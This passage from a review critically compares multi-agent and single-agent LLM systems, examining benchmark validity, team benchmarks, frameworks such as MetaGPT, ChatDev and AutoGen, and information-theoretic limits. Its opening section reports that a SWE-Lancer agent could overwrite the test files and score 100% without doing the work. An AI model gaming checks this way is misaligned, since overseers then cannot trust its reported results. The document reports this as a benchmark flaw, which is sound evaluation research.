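As scores on agent benchmarks rose, researchers began to check whether those scores reflected agents' abilities. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of validity. In a benchmark with task validity, an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. In a benchmark with outcome validity, the checker reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The paper combines these conditions with rules for reporting results in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applies it to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and WebArena. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting.

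Some of the benchmarks had large flaws. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The checker counts these as solved if the airline's records are unchanged, so an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the agent could overwrite the files that tested its work and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests never varied the shape of the input data.

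Errors also lowered scores. OSWorld has agents operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Changes to those sites after the benchmark came out broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

AgentBench was not among the ten, but the two conditions raise doubts about it too. In the database tasks, a reply in the wrong format meant immediate failure, and 53% of runs ended that way, so a model that knew SQL could fail for reasons unrelated to SQL. Two of the tested models also helped write the tasks. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions in about half of the operating system set, and GPT-3.5 Turbo extended and reworded the database set. Each scored highest of all 27 models on the set it had helped to write. GPT-4 led almost everywhere, so its result may be weak evidence of an advantage, but GPT-3.5 Turbo came first in only one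 other environment.

Flaws like these can bias a comparison between a team and a single agent. Some checkers only look for the correct answer somewhere in the reply. On some tasks, τ-bench passes an agent that lists every possible answer, and WebArena ignores irrelevant extra text. A team whose aggregator joins its members' outputs would have several chances to include the right answer, so it would gain points even if no member did better than the single agent.

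*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses human judges instead of automatic checkers. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Like AgentBench, the index doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from that of a better model.

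### Tests built for teams

Many ordinary benchmarks contain little work that a team could divide. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks and sorted them by structure. In both GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98% of the sampled tasks were single jobs or mostly serial ones, in which each step depends on the one before. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, 74% were serial, and only 22% clearly had separate branches that depended on each other. A second agent can still check serial work, as the Critic in Vohra and colleagues' system did, but it has little separate work to do.

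*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to test teams of agents. It has six scenarios. In four of them the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, finding the cause of a database fault or writing software. In the other two, the party game Werewolf and a bargaining simulation, their goals conflict. Each run gets a score for the finished task and a coordination score, which is the average of a language model's marks for planning and for communication.

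The underlying model's strength mattered more than how well the agents coordinated. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.0, but a task score of 0.21. GPT-4o mini scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 for the task. Zhu and colleagues also compared topologies on the research scenario. A network in which agents message each other directly did best and used the fewest tokens, while a tree of planners and sub-planners did worst.

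Only one of their experiments included a single agent. They ran the research scenario with one, three, five and seven agents. The task score rose gradually with team size, but larger teams also make more model calls, and the experiment did not hold those equal. Two other measures changed partly because of how the researchers had defined them. The communication mark is zero if no messages pass, which pulls down a lone agent's coordination score. The milestone score falls with team size for a similar reason. It is

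$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $M$ the number of milestones in the task, and $n_j$ the number of milestones to which agent $j$ contributed. Suppose a team reaches every milestone and each is the work of one agent. The sum is then $M$ and the score is $1/N$, which is 100% for one agent and 14% for a team of seven that did equally well. Zhu and colleagues interpreted the fall as a cost of more complex collaboration, but the formula would produce one anyway.

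*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes teamwork necessary by splitting information among the agents. In one task, two agents hold different halves of the evidence for a HotpotQA question. In another, five agents must find a meeting time without revealing their calendars. In a third, four to eight agents gather resources on a map where each sees only its surroundings. On the HotpotQA questions, requiring messages in a fixed format cut their token count by 45% to 73% and slightly improved scores. In scheduling, a structured record of free and rejected times, together with fixed stages for proposing and voting, raised Qwen-Plus's success rate from 13.5% to 63.5%.

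The map game is the most informative because it includes a condition where the agents can't talk. In the table's last column, the agents decided when a message was worth sending and to whom, and wrote it in a fixed format.

| Model | No memory, no messages | Memory only | Memory and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.6 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.9 | 25.8 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.6 | 50.1 | 60.1 |
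| Qwen-Plus | 38.7 | 53.4 | 62.1 |

With the number of agents held constant, messages added 5 to 10 points. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, giving each agent a record of what it had already seen added more than that. In measuring token use, Chu and colleagues counted messages but not the agents' own reasoning, and their main results don't include a single-agent baseline with access to all the information. They measured how well a team copes when the information has to be split, not whether a developer who has it all in one place should split it.

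### Benchmarks that include a single agent

A second benchmark called MASBENCH, from Salesforce, does compare teams with single agents. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, generated arithmetic word problems that varied in depth (the length of the longest chain of dependent steps), horizon (the number of intermediate answers to carry forward), breadth (the number of results that feed into one step) and parallel (the number of independent parts). To test robustness, they also planted notes with false answers in the problems.

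Ke and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator, a small model called Qwen2.5 7B, to design a team for each problem. When the worker model was equally small, the teams beat a single agent on everything except depth, where the steps have to happen in order. With the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the worker, teams had no advantage on depth, horizon, breadth or parallel. They still did better on robustness, where the single agent often accepted the planted answers and scored close to zero. Ke and colleagues concluded that teams help most when a task is near the limit of what one worker can do.

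The comparison gave the teams an advantage, though, because their orchestrator had trained on thousands of problems of the same type and the single agent had not. The training may have improved robustness by teaching the orchestrator to warn its workers about false notes. Testing a single agent with the same warning in its prompt would show how much of the gain came from having several agents.

On public benchmarks, the trained teams did slightly better than one search agent. They scored 49.0% against 46.4% on HotpotQA, and 11.0% against 8.6% on BrowseComp+, a set of hard search questions. The teams typically ran three or four searches in parallel on BrowseComp+.

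*ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and Chen, 2026) found a larger advantage for teams on scientific data analysis. It tested five methods that design teams automatically, each under two training procedures and all with GPT-5. Nine of the ten setups beat the cheapest single-agent baseline, and the best scored nearly three times as high in about four times the inference time. A cheaper setup got most of the benefit for less than twice the baseline's cost. The teams did better mainly because they produced a realistic number for more of the questions. When the single agent produced one, it was about as good as the teams'. Letting the single agent retry when its analysis produced nothing usable might therefore recover much of the difference.

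Chen and colleagues designed MAC-Bench to suit teams. Each of its 48 tasks, half in business operations and half in software, has three to ten substantial branches, and the results of one branch constrain others. They compared a single ReAct agent with four team systems, using GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash with thinking switched off, and ran each system once per task. Every system had the same cap on total tokens across all model calls, set between 5 and 15 million depending on the task.

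| System | GPT-6 Luna: goals met | GPT-6 Luna: tasks completed | DeepSeek-Flash: goals met | DeepSeek-Flash: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ReAct agent | 17.7% | 2 of 48 | 21.9% | 3 of 48 |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% | 3 of 48 | 23.9% | 2 of 48 |
| Superagent | 9.7% | 1 of 48 | 7.7% | 0 of 48 |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% | 0 of 48 | 7.6% | 0 of 48 |
| AOrchestra | 5.4% | 0 of 48 | 6.0% | 0 of 48 |

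Three of the four teams did much worse than the single agent. Meta-Team met slightly more of the goals, but it had adapted its teams on practice tasks beforehand. Its lead of two to five points is also weak evidence because each task was run only once. No system completed more than three tasks.

Chen and colleagues traced some failures to work that was consistent within a branch but not between branches. In a task about running a market, AOrchestra's workers each produced sensible stall allocations and inspection records, but 39 of the 48 inspections contradicted the allocations. In a Meta-Team run, different workers handled bookings and calendars for 20 volunteers. They noticed the mismatched dates and corrected some, but the two records still disagreed for six volunteers at the end.

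## MetaGPT and other simulated teams: results reported by their builders

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) designed MetaGPT to prevent mismatches between agents' work like those in MAC-Bench three years later. They argued that when developers chain language models together, a detail that one model makes up becomes the next model's starting point, so errors build up as in the game of telephone. They borrowed their remedy from companies, which use standard operating procedures to set who does what, in which order, and what each person must hand over.

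MetaGPT applies such procedures to a simulated software company. The user types a request, which can be as short as "Create a snake game", and a sequence of agents turns it into a program.

### Roles, documents and the message pool

The agents all use the same model, GPT-4 in most of the experiments. Each agent has its own prompt, which gives it a name, a goal and some constraints. Their tools also differ. For example, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code.

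| Role | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Requirements document: goals, user stories, competing products, list of requirements |
| Architect | Requirements document | List of files, data structures, interfaces, diagram of which part calls which |
| Project manager | The design | Task list, with each code file as a separate task |
| Engineer | Task, design and requirements | Code |
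| QA (quality assurance) engineer | Code | Unit tests, which check small parts of the program, and bug fixes |

MetaGPT's agents communicate through documents instead of chatting. Each role writes its output in a fixed format, and the next role works from it. Hong and colleagues thought free conversation encouraged invented facts, and illustrated the problem with a product manager and an architect who exchange greetings and ask about lunch.

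MetaGPT's agents put every document into a shared message pool, so they don't have to ask each other for what they need, which would take more and more exchanges as the team grew. Each agent subscribes only to the messages relevant to its role, so that irrelevant text doesn't fill its context. The architect, for example, follows the requirements document and can ignore the QA engineer's tests. An agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived.

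In early versions of MetaGPT, agents checked code by reading it and missed errors. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent write unit tests and run them. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing code, rewrites the code and tries again, up to three times.

### One request through the line

An appendix to the paper follows a request for a Python program in which the user can draw an image. The product manager writes the first document, but the one printed there describes a different program, a color meter that shows the red, green and blue values of whatever is under the mouse pointer. The document sets goals, gives user stories and lists five competing products with a weakness for each. The architect then picks a standard Python library for the window and another for reading pixels, names four files and, in a section for unclear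 points, writes that the requirement is clear.

From there the documents match the original request. The architect's class diagram and call diagram are for a "Drawing App", and the project manager turns each file into a task. The one code file the appendix prints in full creates a button that opens a color-selection window and stores the user's choice. The QA engineer's tests check that the starting color is black and that the program returns a new color after it is set. The appendix ends with a screenshot of the working drawing program.

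Hong and colleagues probably combined documents from two runs. If it was a single run, the product manager misread the request and the architect didn't notice, which is the kind of error the documents should prevent. Either way, the example isn't evidence that information is preserved in the handovers. The printed test file would also fail if run, because the line that imports the code under test is commented out.

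### Short programming problems

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427 short Python tasks). With one submission per problem, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP. Running the generated code contributed 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

The main comparison uses a score of 67% for GPT-4 on HumanEval, which comes from OpenAI's technical report. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues also ran GPT-4 themselves, five times in each of three ways, and got much higher scores. These are the averages beside MetaGPT's results:

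| System on HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's figure | 67% |
| GPT-4, benchmark prompt only | 72.4% |
| GPT-4, with an instruction to reply only in code | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, with a program extracting the code from its reply | 81.2% |
| MetaGPT without running code | 81.7% |
| MetaGPT | 85.9% |

MetaGPT's lead shrinks from 19 points to about 5 against the best of these baselines, and running the code accounts for 4.2 of those. That leaves half a point for the roles and documents, which is less than one of the 164 problems and well within the variation between GPT-4 runs. Hong and colleagues don't say whether MetaGPT used the same version of GPT-4 as the baseline. They reported no such reruns for MBPP.

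A single agent can also run code, so the natural baseline is a ReAct-style agent that writes a function, tests it and repairs it. Hong and colleagues didn't try one. They also didn't give plain GPT-4 an equal budget. They averaged its five runs, whereas MetaGPT's engineer could make up to four attempts at a problem and use test results to improve them. A fairer baseline would sample several GPT-4 answers and submit the one that passed the most tests that GPT-4 wrote itself.

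### Whole programs

Each HumanEval problem requires only one function, which leaves little for an architect agent to design. Hong and colleagues therefore wrote SoftwareDev, a set of 70 requests for complete programs, and compared the systems on seven of them. Five were games, such as 2048 and Flappy Bird, and the others were a spreadsheet viewer and a customer database. People graded each program's executability from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections it needed, each up to three lines long.

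| Measure | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running code | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Running time (seconds) | 762 | 503 | 541 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens per line | 248.9 | 126.5 | 124.3 |

ChatDev is another simulated software company, but its agents communicate by chatting. MetaGPT has a large lead over ChatDev. Running the code explains little of the lead in this comparison, and its main effect was to reduce the corrections people had to make.

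The sample is very small, though, and the paper's averages are inconsistent. A second table scores the same seven tasks individually, with averages of 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev. Seven whole-number grades can't average the first table's 3.75 (26/7 is 3.71 and 27/7 is 3.86), so the two tables must come from different runs, tasks or gradings. Hong and colleagues ran all 70 tasks only with the version of MetaGPT that doesn't run code. That version averaged 3.36 on all 70 tasks and 3.67 in the seven-task comparison, so those seven may have been easier than most.

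Hong and colleagues also measure productivity in tokens per line of code. MetaGPT used 62% more tokens than ChatDev but wrote more than three times as many lines, which makes it twice as productive by this measure. A system could improve this score by padding its programs, and two of the seven requests ask for concise code that isn't over-designed.

Hong and colleagues never ran GPT-4 alone on SoftwareDev, so their results don't show how it would have done. They tested two single agents, AutoGPT and one built with the LangChain toolkit, but both scored 1, a failure, on all seven tasks. So did AgentVerse, a multi-agent framework. The three systems probably failed because of how the researchers set them up or because they were poorly suited to the tasks.

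The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of framework. On five SoftwareDev tasks, MetaGPT averaged a score of 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with the open model DeepSeek Coder 33B.

### Taking roles away

To find out whether the roles help, Hong and colleagues removed some of them and averaged the results over two tasks:

| Roles | Lines of code | Cost | Manual corrections | Executability |
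|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | $0.92 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | $1.06 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | $1.20 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | $1.25 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.39 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Each added role reduced the number of corrections, and the full team scored 4.0 and cost about 50% more than the engineer alone. With only two tasks, however, changing one program's grade by one point moves the average by half a point.

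The lone engineer is also a poor single-agent baseline. Neither of its programs worked, although GPT-4 could solve about 80% of HumanEval in one call. MetaGPT's engineer normally receives a list of files and interfaces, so without the other roles it may have lacked the input its prompt was written for. A better control would be one agent that writes the requirements, design and task list before it starts coding. That would separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of having several agents. Xu and colleagues' single-conversation versions of team workflows suggest that the procedure may matter more, though they tested different workflows with a smaller model.

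Hong and colleagues never tested MetaGPT without its documents or message pool, so the paper doesn't directly test structured messages. The comparison with ChatDev doesn't isolate their effect, because the two systems also differ in their roles, prompts and steps. Chu and colleagues' MASBench gives better evidence for fixed-format messages, but only for agents that had to communicate.

### CAMEL and ChatDev: agents that talk in pairs

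The simplest team design of 2023 is a conversation between two agents, which *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, called role-playing. A person supplies an idea, such as a trading program, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A third agent turns the idea into a specific task. The trader then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer answers each one and asks for the next. The conversation stops when the trader writes an agreed end marker, or when the conversation reaches 40 messages or one of several other limits.

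Most of the design work went into the prompts, because conversations kept breaking down. The programmer would start giving orders, repeat the trader's instruction, or promise to do something and then not do it. Some pairs repeatedly thanked each other or said goodbye, and in some cases the agents identified the loop but couldn't end it.

Li and colleagues compared CAMEL's solutions with single answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 tasks. CAMEL won 76.3% of 453 human votes, the single answer won 10.4%, and the rest were draws. The two CAMEL agents also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4 condensed their conversation into the solution that voters read. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 because it could read longer texts, and because a summary hid which system had produced the solution. This gave CAMEL an advantage, since a stronger model wrote its final solution. Having GPT-4 rewrite the single answers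 too would have removed that advantage.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds software through conversations between pairs of agents. It splits its three phases (design, coding and testing) into five subtasks. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, in roles such as chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. They talk until two successive revisions leave the code unchanged or ten rounds have passed. Only the result of a subtask goes on to the next phase, so ChatDev passes finished work between phases, as MetaGPT does between roles. To reduce invented code, the agent carrying out the instructions can first ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library.

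Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev on requests from a set of 1,200 that they had generated with a language model and edited by hand. They ran every system on GPT-3.5. They measured the share of programs with no unfinished placeholders, the share that ran, and how closely the code matched the request on a text-similarity score, then multiplied the three to get a quality score.

| System | Complete | Runs | Matches request | Quality | Tokens |
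|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer (single agent) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 7,183 |
| MetaGPT | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 29,279 |
| ChatDev | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 22,949 |

This ranking reverses MetaGPT's, and each group of builders found its own system far ahead of the other's. The difference in models may explain part of this, since MetaGPT did noticeably worse with GPT-3.5 in Hong and colleagues' own tests.

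GPT-Engineer is a fairer baseline than one chat answer, but it used less than a third of ChatDev's tokens, so three attempts would use about as many tokens as one ChatDev run. If each attempt independently had a 36% chance of producing a program that runs, at least one of the three would succeed 74% of the time. The actual rate would probably be lower because failures tend to cluster on hard requests. ChatDev reached 88%, so its gain in programs that run looks real. But those programs may not do what the user asked, and the experiment had no single-agent baseline that could see an error and fix it.

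Qian and colleagues also tested ChatDev with parts removed. Removing the role descriptions from the prompts had the largest effect, cutting quality from 0.40 to 0.22, while removing the requests for details cut it to 0.31. The agents still talked in the same pairs without roles, so this experiment tests the wording of the prompts more than the value of a team. One explanation in the paper is that a programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, while one without a role wrote command-line programs. A user could put the same preference in a prompt to a single agent.

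### AutoGen and AgentVerse: separating the team from its tools

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit for building teams of agents. It defines an agent as anything that can send and receive messages and is backed by a language model, a person, a tool or a mixture of these. Agents reply automatically to each message until a stopping condition applies, and developers set the order of speakers with code or written instructions. In a group chat, a manager picks the next speaker and sends that speaker's reply to everyone.

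The paper's headline result is on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. AutoGen solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. The team consisted of an assistant running on GPT-4 and a second agent that ran the assistant's code and returned the output. Only the assistant used a language model, so by the history test this was a single agent with a code tool, and the 14-point gain is evidence that running code helps.

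Another experiment used the household game ALFWorld. An assistant paired with a program that carried out its actions did about as well as ReAct. Wu and colleagues then added a "grounding" agent that stepped in when the assistant began repeating mistakes and gave it reminders, such as to find and take an object before examining it. The average gain was 15%. Since the reminders were general facts about the game, a program could insert them into a single agent's history in the same way.

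Wu and colleagues came closest to testing teamwork directly, with a system that answers questions about supply chains by writing code. One agent writes the code, another checks whether it is safe, and a third coordinates them. The researchers compared this team with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. The team's F1 score, which penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with GPT-3.5. Separate checking seems to help, and it helped the weaker model more, as the Critic did in Vohra and colleagues' later experiments. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the single agent had the same budget.

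In the same paper's trials, AutoGPT, one of MetaGPT's baselines, failed two mathematics problems on every attempt because it wrote code that never printed the result, so it didn't receive the answers. When Wu and colleagues gave MetaGPT a mathematics problem, which was outside its specialty, it started developing software and usually failed to solve the problem.

*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) has the most useful baseline of the 2023 frameworks. A "recruiter" agent writes descriptions of the experts a task needs. The experts discuss the task, either as equals or with one agent proposing and the others reviewing. They carry out their decision, and an evaluator compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the feedback goes back to the recruiter, which can change the group.

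The researchers tested three versions with both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The first was a single model reasoning step by step. The second, "Solo", kept the recruitment, execution and evaluation steps but had one expert instead of several. The third was the full group.

| Task | GPT-3.5: one pass | GPT-3.5: Solo | GPT-3.5: group | GPT-4: one pass | GPT-4: Solo | GPT-4: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
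| Conversation | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Creative writing | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Mathematics | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

With GPT-4, the group scored 5.5 points higher than one pass on HumanEval, but Solo, a single agent with an evaluator and the chance to try again, scored 3.7 points higher than one pass. The group's 1.8-point lead over Solo amounts to three problems. On four of the five tasks, GPT-4 gained more in going from one pass to Solo than from Solo to a group. The evaluator and the chance to try again therefore seem to account for much of the gain. With GPT-3.5, the group did worse than Solo on mathematics and creative writing. Around 10% of the errors in mathematics came from an agent that abandoned the right answer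 after another agent wrongly criticized it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the group had no clear advantage over Solo on the first four tasks, and argued that the benchmarks measure too little. In one unscored example, they asked for advice on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio, and the group gave more specific suggestions than Solo, such as testing the soil to make sure the tank would be stable.

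Chen and colleagues also wrote ten tasks that each needed at least two tools. The group completed nine, and a ReAct agent completed three. In six of its seven failures, the ReAct agent stopped before meeting all the requirements. In one group run, an agent skipped the search for similar games, and the evaluator caught the omission. An evaluator that sends unfinished work back could help a single agent in the same way. The paper reports no Solo result for these ten tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the group and how much from the evaluator.

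### MacNet and a thousand agents

The other frameworks used a handful of agents. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) tested whether teams keep improving as they grow, using a system called *MacNet*. Its network has an "actor" at each node and a "critic" on each link. The links have directions and never form a loop, so work only moves forward. A critic comments on one actor's work, and the next actor revises it. That actor passes on only the revised work, without the conversation that led to it, so in the densest network the longest context grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of its square.

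The largest networks had 64 nodes. If every pair of nodes is linked, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 links, and one critic per link plus the 64 node agents makes 2,080 agents. Most of the paper's "over a thousand agents" are therefore critics, each responsible for one link and taking part in exchanges of at most three rounds.

Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. The paper fits this with a logistic curve:

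$$f(|V|) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log|V| - \alpha)}} + \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of nodes, $\delta$ is the starting level, $\gamma$ is the total gain, $\alpha$ sets the size at which growth is fastest, and $\beta$ sets how steep it is. The paper suggests 16 nodes as a reasonable size. It calls the pattern a "collaborative scaling law", but the evidence for a law is thin, because doubling from 1 to 64 nodes gives only seven sizes per topology and the curve has four adjustable parameters. All the main experiments used GPT-3.5.

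The comparison with other methods used smaller networks of about four nodes. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | MMLU (general knowledge) | HumanEval | Software requests | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.354 | 0.610 | 0.722 | 0.617 | 0.576 |
| AgentVerse | 0.298 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.540 | 0.581 |
| MacNet, chain | 0.663 | 0.372 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
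| MacNet, star | 0.446 | 0.555 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.627 |
| MacNet, random links | 0.688 | 0.524 | 0.805 | 0.591 | 0.652 |

MacNet's random network had the highest average, but its lead over chain of thought comes entirely from MMLU. Without MMLU, chain of thought averages 0.65, the random network 0.64 and the star network 0.69. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. Chain of thought scored only 0.354 and GPTSwarm, a multi-agent baseline, scored 0.237, which suggests that something was wrong with the baselines' prompts or scoring. On HumanEval, all six MacNet topologies scored below a single model using chain of thought.

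Unlike the other builders, MacNet's builders gave the baselines as many model calls as the networks, using majority votes on questions with fixed answers and picking the best of several attempts on open-ended tasks. Voting improved scores by only 0.9% and stopped helping at about eight agents. This makes it less likely that MacNet's gains came just from making more calls. But the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens, and the networks' outputs grew 7.5 times longer between 1 and 16 nodes. MacNet's builders acknowledge that longer outputs do better on measures sensitive to length.

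### Later tests and what became of the frameworks

The original scores are now of historical interest. They describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models can do much of what the frameworks had to provide, such as planning, running code and fixing errors. The software teams did poorly when other researchers later tested them. In *E2EDev* (2025), a benchmark of building complete programs, plain GPT-4o mini scored 44.8 on one measure of effectiveness. ChatDev scored 33.2 with the same model, and MetaGPT scored zero. The plain model needed at most three calls, while MetaGPT needed more than ten. MetaGPT's zero may mean that its output didn't fit the test setup, so it is weak evidence about the quality of its code. ChatDev's lower score is harder to attribute to the test setup.

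Newer tests also involve much more work. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) compared three workflows, including a single agent, on Gemini 2.5 models. The best configuration used one of the other two workflows, but met only about half of the requirements. It read 5.24 million tokens per project, more than 160 times MetaGPT's total in 2023, and cost about $7. Researchers have also studied failed runs from MetaGPT and ChatDev.

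AutoGen had a longer commercial life, but Microsoft has since replaced it. In October 2025 the company introduced Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, Microsoft said AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches but no new features. Microsoft (2026) called Agent Framework AutoGen's successor in February, and the company released version 1.0 in April for developers building a single assistant or a team.

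## Theory: what communication between agents can add

The frameworks of 2023 assumed that agents who talk to each other can reach answers one agent would miss. Whether they can depends partly on what each agent sees. If they all work from the same evidence, information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, limits what their messages can add.

### The limit when everyone sees the same evidence

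Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question and $C$ everything a single agent can read about it. Their mutual information, $I(Y;C)$, measures how much reading $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. In a team, some agents read $C$ and write messages $M$, and another agent answers from the messages.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* starts from the premise that the agents write $M$ by processing $C$, perhaps with some random choices, and that nothing else connects $M$ to the answer. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

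$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

A summary can't add relevant facts that were missing from the text it summarizes, and it may lose some. Let $C$ be the original text, $M$ the messages agents write from it, and $P_e(X)$ the lowest error rate that any reader could achieve from $X$. Then $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$. An agent that has $C$ could write the same messages itself and answer from them by the same rule, so it could be right at least as often as the team.

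In a debate, though, agents read the question as well as the messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version that covers this case. Every agent sees $X_{\text{shared}}$, and agent $i$ may also see some private evidence $X_i$. If the private evidence adds nothing about the answer, the transcript $H$ of the whole conversation adds nothing either:

$$I(Y; X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0$$

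The proof goes message by message. The first message depends only on its sender's evidence and on chance. Each later message also depends on the messages before it, so the whole transcript depends only on the agents' evidence and on chance. The result holds for any number of agents and rounds, and for any set of roles.

The argument also assumes that the reader makes ideal use of whatever it reads, and that no outside information, such as a test result or a web page, arrives during the conversation.

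### Why real models escape the limit

A Sudoku grid determines its own solution, so an ideal reasoner would always solve it without help. A language model may fail several times and then succeed after another agent points out a repeated digit. The message contains no information that the grid lacked, but it saves the model some work it had been doing badly.

Extra computation on the same evidence helps for the same reason, with or without messages. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, voting over 16 samples raised a small model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 41% to 58%. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether debate or voting does better with equal computation, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi leaves that to experiment. Tran and Kiela present their argument as a comparison of teams and single agents with equal budgets of thinking tokens, but their proof doesn't include a token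 budget. Their support for the equal-budget claim comes from experiments, in which single agents matched or beat teams at all but the smallest budget.

Mathematics is a good place to look for gains of this kind, because the problem statement contains all the evidence. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems in a set called ArXivMath. Independent agents solved 35% of them (about 8), a team of four solved 57% (about 13), and a system that worked in phases solved 78% (about 18). Lattimer and colleagues explain that agents tend to get stuck in one line of reasoning, so their system explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. Part of the gain could also come from extra computation, unless the three arrangements used similar amounts. Either way, the shared-evidence theorem does not limit how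 much a current model can gain from being organized differently.

Long contexts also break the assumption of ideal reading, because models overlook relevant facts in long or cluttered texts. Tran and Kiela therefore replace $C$ with $\tilde{C}_\alpha$, the part of the context that a single agent effectively uses when its reading is degraded by an amount $\alpha$. More degradation can only raise the lowest achievable error. The theorem still guarantees that the messages contain no more information than $C$, but they may contain more than $\tilde{C}_\alpha$. A team whose members each read a short piece carefully could therefore pass on facts that one agent would have overlooked in the full text. For this to help, the members have to read their pieces better than one agent reads the whole, and their messages must not lose more information than the careful reading gains.

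When agents run experiments, each one collects results that the others haven't seen, so the assumption that they share the same evidence no longer holds, even if they started from the same instructions. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without assigned roles share notes and files through a common directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of $k$ agents solved as many tasks as $4k$ independent ones, though this compares the number of agents, not the tokens they used. Four agents also wrote a 1,957-byte program for recognizing handwritten digits, while the best human solution took 2,461 bytes. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or when progress has no clear measure.

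### When each agent holds part of the evidence

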